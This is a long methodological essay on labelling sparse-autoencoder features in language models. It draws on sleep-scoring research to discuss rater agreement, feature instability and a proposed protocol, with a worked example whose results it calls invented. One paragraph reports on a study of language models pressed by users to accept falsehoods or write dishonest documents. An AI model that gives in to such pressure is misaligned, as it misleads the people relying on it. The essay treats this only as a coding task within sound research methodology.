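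Recording the model's exact version is a necessary first step. Beňová and colleagues, for instance, specify the dated release of o3 they used. Models with published weights are safer because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later.

For other models, researchers can detect a change by repeating a test on a fixed set of windows. Suppose a judge answers the same 500 windows twice in one day and changes ten answers. If it changes 40 answers when the researchers repeat the test three months later, something other than ordinary variation is probably responsible. If people have also judged these windows, the researchers can see whether the new version agrees with them more or less than the old one did. Either way, the researchers should rescore the old labels before comparing them with new ones.

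## Where the comparison with sleep scoring fails

Interpretability researchers can borrow sleep medicine's statistics and study designs, but labelling features differs from staging sleep in some ways that make it harder and others that make it easier.

| | Sleep scoring | Feature labelling | Effect on labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Five fixed stages | Open text | Harder to measure agreement, easier to record something new |
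| Examples of each category | Hundreds in one night | For most features, none that a person has seen | Harder |
| Starting again | The night stays the same under any manual | A retrained SAE may contain different features | Harder |
| Checking an answer | Only against other scorers | Against the feature's recorded activity | Easier |
| Experiments | Nobody can replay a night with one thing changed | Researchers can rerun the network and change one feature | Easier |

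### Open text and unseen features

Two scorers choosing among the five sleep stages at random would agree on a fifth of epochs, but two explainers choosing labels at random would almost never write the same one. So if two unrelated models both write "password-cracking tools", they have almost certainly detected the same pattern. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because two different labels may describe the same thing, whereas N2 and N3 always refer to different stages.

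Sleep scorers also get far more practice with each category. According to *Polysomnography in Transition*, N2 makes up around 45% of a healthy adult's sleep, which comes to about 380 epochs in seven hours. What a scorer learns about N2 from one sleeper helps with the next. Someone who has judged 500 features has learned useful habits, such as looking at weak activity, but the next feature is still a new category with its own boundary.

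An agreement study can show less about features than about sleep stages. A kappa for N3 applies to later N3 epochs from similar patients, but a kappa from 100 randomly chosen features describes the dictionary as a whole and gives little information about any one feature that nobody has examined.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

When sleep scorers switch manuals, the recording they score stays the same. *Large-Scale Validation of a Dual Cross-Attention Network for Automated Sleep Staging* shows 45 minutes of sleep staged under both the 1968 and the 2007 rules. The two versions differ in detail, but their overall pattern is much the same.

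In feature labeling, the closest equivalent of the sleeper is the language model's activity, which doesn't change when a researcher retrains the SAE. The SAE is more like the scoring manual, since it determines which categories there are to label. But a committee rarely revises the manual, and it publishes the changes when it does, while an SAE's categories can change every time a researcher retrains it with a new random seed.

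Paulo and Belrose measured how much the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) change between training runs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. A program then paired the features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

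Some of the features without a counterpart had good labels. One feature's label, which described words common in legal and other formal language, had a detection score of 0.91. The label for the nearest feature in the other SAE described punctuation and short words, and scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and features shared by more SAEs had higher scores on average. Still, judges could agree on an accurate label for a feature that another SAE doesn't contain.

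This instability depends on how researchers train the SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three settings for the number of features active at once. With 64 active, 64% of features recurred in both of the other SAEs, compared with 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256. At 256, most features were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. Both studies compared only decoder directions, a looser test than the one behind the 42%.

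The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference was 2% after five million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

The unstable features seem to matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and this still degraded the SAE's reconstruction much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. A feature for a broad concept is therefore less likely to be unstable than one for a word fragment.

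Researchers can also estimate the risk without retraining. Lim and colleagues used six measurements from a single SAE to predict which features would recur, and their method ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to those of other features. To their surprise, features with close neighbors were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

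Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs, taken together, cover much the same region of the model's activity. Two surveyors can map the same field with axes turned at different angles, and both can still locate every point. If SAEs divide a region this way, a label for one of its features describes a real pattern, but the choice of that pattern over its neighbours is partly arbitrary.

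Better training may remove some of the instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change in method that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike. It also attributes another method's apparent gains in stability to giving the SAEs the same starting weights. Using the same seed every time would make features perfectly reproducible, but no closer to what the model uses.

### Agreement on a convention

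The same objection applies to any attempt to standardise labels. If everybody learns the same convention, agreement will rise even if the convention divides things in the wrong places. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a Taiwanese study in which 70 scorers took a test before and after eight online lectures. Their agreement rose from 74.6% to 82.3%. They had presumably learned to apply the rules more uniformly, but that doesn't show whether the rules divide sleep well.

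Some sleep researchers doubt that the standard stages describe sleep well. Sleep deepens gradually, but each 30-second epoch gets only the stage that fills most of it. The scoring rules don't limit the number of mixed epochs, so an unstable night can look stable in the chart. *Sleep architecture based on sleep depth and propensity* points out that the rules also had to suit people scoring by eye. The rules ignore differences in depth within a stage.

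A hypnodensity chart keeps the five stages and shows how opinion divides among them. The *odds ratio product* (ORP) replaces them with a continuous scale from 0 (very deep sleep) to 2.5 (fully awake). Younes (2023), in *New insights and potential clinical implications of the odds ratio product*, explains the calculation:

1. Every three seconds, a program measures the strength of the brain waves in four frequency bands.
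2. It ranks each strength from 0 to 9 against a reference collection, which gives a four-digit code.
3. It looks up how often that code occurred in the collection when the sleeper was awake or briefly aroused.
4. It divides this percentage by 40, so a code that occurred in such periods 20% of the time gets 0.5.

The ORP of an epoch correlates closely with the chance that the sleeper will wake or stir in the next epoch (r² = 0.98). That figure comes from averages over many epochs at each level, so predictions for single epochs would be much less accurate. Still, it suggests the scale measures depth of sleep. Younes also reports that sleepers become harder to rouse as slow waves strengthen, but only up to about the point where N3 begins. Someone with no N3 may therefore still sleep deeply. The boundary between N2 and N3, which caused so much disagreement in the Sleep Revolution study, may reflect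 the strength of slow waves more than the depth of sleep.

The ORP still depends on human judgement. Its reference table comes from recordings that two technologists scored by hand, according to *Association between sleep microarchitecture and cognition in obstructive sleep apnea*. Researchers rebuilt the measure for *Regional and network patterns of sleep-depth-associated brain diffusion changes* (2026) and validated it by checking how well it matched the stages scorers had assigned. Younes, who developed the ORP, acknowledges that nearly all the evidence is retrospective and that doctors shouldn't use the measure to manage patients until prospective studies confirm it.

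The boundary between wakefulness and sleep may be natural rather than a convention. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) combined about 50 measurements of brain waves into a single distance from sleep. In a dataset of about 1,000 people, this distance stayed fairly steady and then fell abruptly in the last few minutes before sleep, as it would at a tipping point. In 71% of the people whose data fitted the model, the tipping point came during an epoch scored as wake, so the manual may put the boundary slightly too late.

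Defenders of the stages argue mainly that they are useful. *Deciphering Insomnia* says that shared rules let sleep centres compare their results, and *Polysomnography in Transition* criticises the rules but credits them with decades of consistency and growth. *Temporally Continuous Automated Sleep-Wake Classification Using Deep Learning* calls fixed epochs critical to establishing the field, though it proposes to do without them. In the wearable-sensor study that compared the two manuals, the stages made it possible to combine datasets scored under both, by merging the lighter stages into one category and the deeper stages into another.

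How useful sleep stages are depends on the purpose. Rosenberg, who helped create the academy's programme for scorers, wonders in the AAST essay whether clinics still need stages, since a home test can diagnose sleep apnoea without them. But diagnosing narcolepsy still requires recognising REM sleep.

The defence seems right, within limits. A convention can make studies comparable without being true, provided that researchers keep the data others would need to draw the boundaries differently. Younes could report the ORP for nearly 5,800 people in the Sleep Heart Health Study because their recordings were kept along with their sleep stages. For features, the equivalent is to keep the recorded activity and the windows as well as the label.

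### What a fixed codebook would hide

A codebook is riskier for features than stages are for sleep, because researchers often use SAEs to find things they weren't looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes open-ended discovery as what SAEs were designed for. When researchers already know which concept they want, a classifier trained to detect it is a more direct tool. Requiring every feature to fit a list of known concepts would remove much of the reason for training an SAE.

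Some patients with neurodegenerative diseases lose so many of the usual signs of the sleep stages that their sleep doesn't fit any of them. Researchers have proposed the term "undifferentiated" sleep for these cases, but a scorer who follows the manual still has to choose one of the five stages.

Agreement figures could stay high even if the codebook failed to cover some features' meanings. Suppose that no entry covers the meanings of 30 features in a sample of 1,000. If the raters all choose the same nearest entry for each, they agree perfectly on those features. Even if they disagree on all 30, raw agreement falls by only three percentage points.

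The damage is much smaller if raters write free-text labels first and the codebook is used only to sort them afterwards. This also preserves distinctions finer than the codebook's entries.

### Testing labels by their causal predictions

Sleep researchers can play a noise to a sleeper, but they can't replay the same night without it. Interpretability researchers can run a network twice on identical text and change a single feature the second time. This allows them to test a label by its predictions, whatever the raters think of it. Barez and colleagues list three criteria, which the giving-back feature can illustrate:

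- *Necessity*: when researchers switch the feature off, the network should write less about returning things.
- *Sufficiency*: when they activate only this feature, the network should write about returning things.
- *Specificity*: the change should affect that subject and leave others, such as buying or lending, alone.

Each test can fail for reasons unrelated to the label. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that switching off one feature may do nothing if other features carry the same information or the network can recover it from another word. Amplifying a feature, which researchers call *steering*, puts the network into a state it wouldn't normally reach, and there is no natural choice of how much to amplify it.

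A feature can also respond to a concept without causing the network to write about it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for features that matched given concepts. Many of the features they chose distinguished the right texts well, but only a few reliably steered what the network wrote. For Portuguese, four of the AI models chose features that had no relevant effect on any of six test prompts. "Portuguese text" might still be an accurate label for when such a feature is active.

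Steering experiments need controls as much as label scores do. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports steering features at three strengths. For the selected features, the effect grew with each increase in strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. If strength made no difference, the three effects would come out in rising order only one time in six. Most of the pattern therefore comes from steering more strongly, regardless of which feature is steered.

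Some tests that look causal don't measure the network's behaviour. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, removed single features from the recorded activity of a network that designs molecules. In the larger effects, the property they expected to change became harder to read from the activity, by 8 to 23 times as much as other properties did. But they never reran the network, and an untrained network contained nearly all the same information, so the test shows where the information is but not whether the network uses it.

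### Whether labels still matter

Researchers who mainly want to control or monitor a model may conclude that labels are a distraction. They care whether an intervention works, and that may not even require stable features. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a hundredth of the data did almost as well as the reference on several tasks, although hardly any of their features matched. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve physics equations, where a measure of causal effects stayed stable even though the SAE's features changed with the seed. However, that measure was stable across retrained networks, so the result doesn't directly test what happens when only the SAE changes.

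If control is the only goal, SAE features also have to be judged against simpler methods. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) cites benchmarks in which steering with SAE features does worse than the alternatives.

The best reply is that causal tests can expose a wrong label only on a feature that somebody chooses to test, and people still use labels to make that choice. Barez and colleagues describe a method for removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological toxins, from a model. Researchers search the labels for features related to that knowledge, then edit the parts of the network that activate them. If a toxin feature has the label "names of plants", the search will miss it, and successful tests on the other features will not reveal the omission.

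Researchers can also choose features without labels. *ScopeSAE* (2026) picked features by comparing their activity on helpful and harmful answers, then amplified and suppressed them. Amplifying the "helpful" features gave a win rate of 62.5%, and suppressing them gave 35.0%. The "harmful" features showed the opposite pattern. No other method in the comparison moved the results in the expected direction in all four conditions. But this approach requires researchers to know the concept in advance and have examples of it. To find an unexpected feature, they have to browse the dictionary, and with millions of features that means reading labels.

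Causal tests also need raters. Someone has to decide whether a steered text is about returning things or just about money, and two raters may disagree or make the same mistake. Researchers who prefer causal tests to label scores therefore still have to measure how well their raters agree.

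## A protocol for labelling features

Separate studies support most steps of the procedure proposed below, but no group seems to have tested such a procedure as a whole on a neural network's features, so nobody knows how much each step would add to the others.

The closest test used conversations instead of features. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) examined how 60 language models responded when a user pressed them to accept a falsehood, write a dishonest document or approve a bad plan. Parikh wrote a codebook from 40 transcripts, revised it once and froze it. Six language models then coded every transcript. Three people (Parikh and two student assistants with about 45 minutes of training) independently coded 50 transcripts that were not used for the codebook's examples. On the 17 codes for how a model responded, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 among the people and 0.66 among the models.

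Parikh then adjudicated all three people's answers, and their alpha rose to 0.79. Parikh acknowledges that this figure largely measures one adjudicator's consistency. At least three of the six models had proposed 112 of the 113 marks that Parikh accepted, so the adjudicated answers may also be biased towards the models. Four of the six models passed the alternative annotator test against the people's original answers, but none passed against the adjudicated ones. The study shows that a small team can carry out such a procedure, but it does not show that adjudication made the codes more accurate.

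### The steps

1. Decide what the labels are for and whether the raters will name features, match windows to labels or judge interpretability, because agreement on one of these doesn't imply agreement on the others.

2. Write a codebook with borderline cases. The two annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues seem to have disagreed mainly because they drew one boundary in different places, which a worked example might have settled. A language model can write the first draft, since two model runs in Parikh's study arrived at 15 and 17 of the 17 categories. But three other models could hardly predict which codes people would apply consistently (a correlation of 0.28), so people have to try the codebook out. Some ambiguity will probably remain. In *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026), two raters discussed their disagreements and rewrote their codebook.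 Agreement on one category rose from "moderate" to "substantial", but they didn't fully resolve the ambiguity in another.

3. Train the raters on shared examples with feedback, using features outside the sample. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that people absorb such feedback but a model needs it in writing, so anything the training settles should go into the codebook. A good result on practice items isn't enough. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that retrieve documents, all 32 annotators scored at least 95% on 100 practice items. On one question about the real papers, pairs of annotators still agreed only 74.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.546. Feedback can also teach raters a panel's habits, as the monthly tests for sleep scorers may do.

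4. Have two or more raters label the same random sample independently. They shouldn't see one another's answers or the label score, and they should write their own label before they see the model's, because people tend to stay close to a draft. The raters should come from different research groups, since sleep scorers from one centre agree with each other more than with outsiders.

5. Repeat some items a few weeks later, in a new order, because raters who agree at first may change their minds, as two sleep technologists often did.

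6. Use different models as explainer and judge, preferably from different companies, to reduce the risk of a shared misreading. With judges from several companies, researchers can also recalculate the results without each company's judges in turn, as Parikh did.

7. Test each label on windows that the explainer hasn't seen. The inactive windows should include some that resemble active ones, such as windows about lending or buying for the giving-back feature. In a fuzzing test, the marks should follow the same pattern in active and inactive windows, because Chen found that a rule that ignored the label could outscore the judges. Repeat the test with shuffled labels as a control.

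8. Repeat the test on several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score on one draw was a poor guide to its score on the next, which their Stability Check is meant to detect. Choosing between two labels for the same feature is harder still. When Chen compared alternative labels for 49 features, the two halves of a test set favoured different labels for 25% to 31% of them.

9. Adjudicate disagreements, but keep the original ratings and calculate agreement from them. Save each rating when the rater makes it. The published data for *Protection Is Not One Event* count two annotators as agreeing wherever the log shows no disagreement, so a disagreement that nobody logged would look like agreement. Researchers should also decide in advance which differences are worth settling. For *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* (2026), three physicians marked the times at which sleep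 stages changed and resolved only differences of more than ten seconds.

10. Allow "equivocal" and "no label", since a forced choice hides uncertainty. A rater who marks a feature as equivocal should still give a best answer, so that nobody can use the mark to avoid deciding. Three pathologists worked this way for Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. They gave every biopsy a diagnosis and also noted whether it was borderline. The "no label" answers should stay in the results. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) left out the questions on which both annotators had abstained. The same rule would make a dictionary look better by removing the features that nobody can name.

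11. Recheck a fixed set of items after any change of model, settings or prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had one model compare two business plans on a 100-point scale. Its average score rose from 55 to 65 when they raised its reasoning effort. Researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. When Chen sent identical inputs to the judge Jev again, fewer than 10% of its values matched exactly, but the correlation between the two runs was at least 0.995.

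### A dictionary of 10,000 features

Suppose a language model has labelled all 10,000 features in a dictionary, and a research group wants to know how far people can rely on the labels when searching the dictionary. The group first sets aside the features with too few active windows to test, and reports how many there are. There can be many. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, required exactly ten active windows and lost 51% of their features for Apertus.

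The group then draws 300 of the remaining features at random. Two raters from different laboratories read windows from each feature's whole range of activity and write their own label. Then they see the model's label and choose one of four verdicts:

- *Fits*: the label describes the feature.
- *Wrong breadth*: the label has the right idea but is too broad or too narrow.
- *Wrong*: the feature has a pattern, but the label describes something else.
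- *No label*: the rater can't find a pattern to describe.

If the raters agree on 240 of the 300 features, agreement is 80%. The 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. Its width depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary, so 300 features from a dictionary of a million would give nearly the same precision. To halve the interval, the group would need 1,200 features.

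The other 60 features go to adjudication. A third rater judges each one without seeing the first two verdicts, and then all three raters read one another's reasons. If they still disagree, the feature stays unresolved. The next two tables use invented results to show what the group might report.

| Verdict | First rater | Second rater | Both raters | Agreement on this verdict | Kappa against the rest | After adjudication |
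|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | 194 | 190 | 172 | 90% | 0.71 | 194 |
| Wrong breadth | 51 | 55 | 30 | 57% | 0.47 | 43 |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 | 14 | 58% | 0.55 | 18 |
| No label | 31 | 31 | 24 | 77% | 0.75 | 27 |
| Unresolved | | | | | | 18 |

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Features set aside for too few active windows | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| Overall agreement before adjudication | 80% (interval 75.5% to 84.5%), kappa 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) |
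| Same rater again after four weeks, 30 features each | Same verdict on 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Features that both raters marked as equivocal | 12 (4%) |
| Features unresolved after adjudication | 18 (6%) |
| Test windows | Five draws per feature, each with ten active and ten inactive windows |
| Mean detection score, two judges | 0.78 and 0.76 |
| The same with shuffled labels | 0.51 and 0.50 |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.52 |
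| ICC of detection scores | 0.40 for one draw, 0.77 for the average of five |
| Judges and people on the same 600 windows | Mean kappa 0.66 between a judge and a person, 0.68 between two people |
| Versions | Exact versions and settings of the explainer and judges, with the prompts and codebook |

The overall kappa of 0.63 looks respectable, but it doesn't show that agreement is weak in one category. If 34 of the 60 disputes are between "fits" and "wrong breadth", the codebook needs a clearer rule about breadth, and more training on the other verdicts would help little. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026) similarly breaks down agreement in two sleep datasets by stage, because scorers differ most on brief and rare stages such as N1.

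After adjudication, the model's label fits 65% of the sampled features, with an interval from 59% to 70%. The estimate applies only to the 8,000 features with enough active windows, so about 4,700 to 5,600 of them have a usable label. The sample gives no information about the other 2,000. If every unresolved label counted as fitting, the estimate would be 71%, so the group should publish both figures.

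The raters matched their own earlier verdicts 85% of the time, only slightly more often than they matched each other. This suggests that personal habits cause little of the disagreement, though the 85% is based on 60 repeats and could be off by about nine points either way.

The group should also publish each rater's verdicts and the windows they were based on. If more people take part, it could add the share of raters who chose the final verdict. *Dreem Open Datasets* (2019) similarly weights each sleep epoch according to how many scorers chose the consensus stage.

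The next table estimates the labour, assuming four minutes per feature and ten seconds per window.

| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Write the codebook and try it out | 12 |
| Train three raters, four hours each | 12 |
| Label 300 features twice | 40 |
| Repeat 30 features per rater | 4 |
| Adjudicate 60 features | 10 |
| Judge 600 windows, three people | 5 |
| Analyse and write up the results | 16 |
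| Total | 99 |

The times are guesses, and a pilot should replace them with measurements. If a feature takes ten minutes instead of four, the total is about 170 hours. The automated tests take less time. Testing 300 features with two judges, five draws and a shuffled control needs 6,000 calls if each call covers 20 windows, which would take about six hours at the speed that van der Ben and colleagues reported.

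### Requirements for different uses

Few projects need every step, because a mistake in a label matters more for some uses than for others.

| | Comparing dictionaries | Steering or monitoring with one feature | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features to test | A random sample from each dictionary | Every feature chosen, and those most similar to it | None individually |
| Human raters | At least two, who rate both dictionaries without knowing which is which | At least two per feature | None |
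| Draws | Several, with the same procedure for both | Enough for a reliable score on that feature | One |
| Further tests | Dictionaries retrained with other seeds | Effect of changing the feature, and errors on ordinary text | None |
| Result to report | Difference between averages, with its interval | Error rates for that label | A note that the label is untested |

Noise in single features' scores does little harm to a comparison of dictionaries, but the sample must still be large enough. If about 65% of the labels in each of two dictionaries fit, and the group samples 300 features from each, the difference is uncertain by 7.6 percentage points either way, so a lead of five points would be inconclusive.

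A model judge can extend the comparison to every feature with enough active windows, but it may be more lenient towards one dictionary than the other. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a small average error can bias a result if the error is related to what the researchers are comparing. Researchers can use the human sample to correct for this. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of the labels for those 8,000 features. In the sample of 300, it accepts 74% and the human raters accept 65%. The judge is nine points too lenient, so the corrected figure is 66%. If it accepts 78% for a second dictionary but is 14 points too lenient there, the corrected figure is 64%, and that dictionary's apparent lead of three points becomes a deficit of two.

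Someone who picks a single feature needs much stronger evidence about that feature. The highest score out of thousands is probably partly luck, so the researcher should test the chosen feature again on windows that weren't used to choose it. For steering, the label also has to describe the feature's effect. Liu and colleagues had their annotators rate the description of what activates a feature separately from the description of what it promotes, and a steering study should do the same.

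For monitoring, the important figures are the rates of false alarms and misses on ordinary text. If a researcher checks 300 random activations and all of them fit the label, the true share of false alarms is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To find misses, the researcher needs a separate sample of texts that fit the label, because a sample of activations leaves out the texts where the feature did not activate.

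An untested label is good enough for browsing, as long as it is clearly marked as untested. The website could show the number of windows behind each label and, if the explainer ran more than once, the alternative labels. Anyone who wants to base a claim on a feature they found by browsing should first test its label as they would for a single chosen feature.

Camuffo and colleagues also vary their requirements by type of study. They ask researchers to reduce and report variation in exploratory studies, to follow the full protocol in predictive studies, and to add a human sample and correct for the model's errors in studies that test hypotheses. A comparison of dictionaries belongs in the last group. They suggest that experts annotate 5% to 10% of the material, which would be 500 to 1,000 features here. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, though, because precision depends on how many features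 the experts annotate, not on their share of the dictionary.

### Existing reporting guidance

Medical researchers have had the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for such studies since 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists 15 items to report, including how researchers chose the sample size, the raters' training and experience, whether the ratings were independent, and the uncertainty of the estimates. The worked example would satisfy most of these, but it could easily miss the item on the population of raters. Two SAE researchers might represent SAE researchers in general, but not the lawyers or doctors who may later read the labels.

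*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers report information about annotators that helps readers interpret the annotations, and not collect sensitive personal details without need. For feature labels, the annotators' experience with SAEs and knowledge of the subject probably matter most.

*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends deciding, before a study begins, which population of raters it concerns and whether it will examine differences between raters or within one rater. A group can't measure differences within one rater from a single round of ratings, so it needs to schedule repeats in advance.

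GRRAS has gaps for this purpose. It has no item on how researchers established the reference answer, which Oster and colleagues proposed adding after using GRRAS, and none on unclear cases. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for a review that adapts GRRAS to judge the quality of studies, includes the handling of missing or indeterminate data. GRRAS also predates language models as raters, and its successor may not cover them. The literature review that will inform the new version, described in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026), excludes data on the reliability of automated systems.

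Guidance for language models fills part of this gap. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers biomedical research. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) includes a completed checklist with three items on annotation, apparently from this guideline. Under these items, researchers report the annotation instructions with examples, the share of the data that more than one annotator labelled and how well those annotators agreed, and the background of the annotators or the characteristics of the models.

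*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer checklist for the behavioural and social sciences, which also appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). It covers the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs, and whether people annotated the material independently or only approved the model's output afterwards. Feature labels need this last distinction because a person who approves a model's label hasn't shown that they would have written a similar one. The checklist makes comparison with other models optional, but a second judge should be standard for feature labels.

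Neither GRRAS nor GUIDE-LLM calls for shuffled labels or for the score of a rule that ignores the label. In most annotation studies, people choose the texts before anyone knows the answers, but in a label test, a program chooses the windows by the feature's activity, so how the test is built can reveal the answer. This is the main reason feature labelling needs some rules of its own.

The protocol by Camuffo and colleagues is the closest to the one proposed here. It includes a "cannot judge" option, a fixed audit set to rerun after every version change, and independent human review when kappa falls below 0.4. Its sampling plan would need to change because it requires too many answers. For a single category label, it recommends at least three prompt wordings and 20 answers to each wording from each of two model families, or at least 120 answers per item. With 100 windows for each of 300 features,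 that would be at least 3.6 million answers.

Much of that effort would be better spent on new windows. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores changed far more with which windows were drawn than with the wording of the label. They didn't vary the wording of the judge's instructions, so a group should still try two or three versions of the instructions on a small part of the sample.

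### Cost and early standards

A hundred hours of work is a lot for a paper whose main subject is something else, but a group can reduce it considerably by accepting less precision. With 100 features, the double labelling takes about 13 hours, and an agreement of 80% is uncertain by eight points either way. That precision is enough to separate good agreement from poor, and is more than most existing rating studies provide.

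Human checks also don't always cost more than the labels themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues paid online workers $0.72 to test one label. One of the labelling methods they compared, an AI agent that runs its own experiments, cost about $0.65 per neuron in one image model and $1.16 in another, based on 100 neurons in each. They caution that online workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, so a dictionary with many technical features would need more expensive raters.

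A more serious objection is that standards could fix a young field's methods too early. Sleep researchers still use 30-second epochs, which date from when sleep was recorded on paper, and interpretability researchers haven't yet agreed whether to label SAE features or neurons. Pittelkow and colleagues note that reporting guidelines don't prescribe how to design a study, so the objection doesn't apply to the sample report. It still applies to the 11 steps, because they prescribe a design.

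But the steps leave open the parts most likely to change. Raters write labels in free text, so no committee has to decide in advance which concepts a model can have. The four verdicts apply to neurons as well as SAE features. A group that changes its codebook can compare the old and new versions on the same sample. If the group has kept the windows and the recorded activity, others can relabel the features under different rules.

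A pass mark for kappa would be the greater danger. Journals or benchmarks that required a kappa of 0.8 would encourage researchers to choose vague categories and easy features. Parikh faced a similar temptation when a third version of the codebook raised agreement among the models but not their agreement with any person's original answers, and rejected that version. Reporting requirements without a pass mark would give researchers less reason to make such changes.
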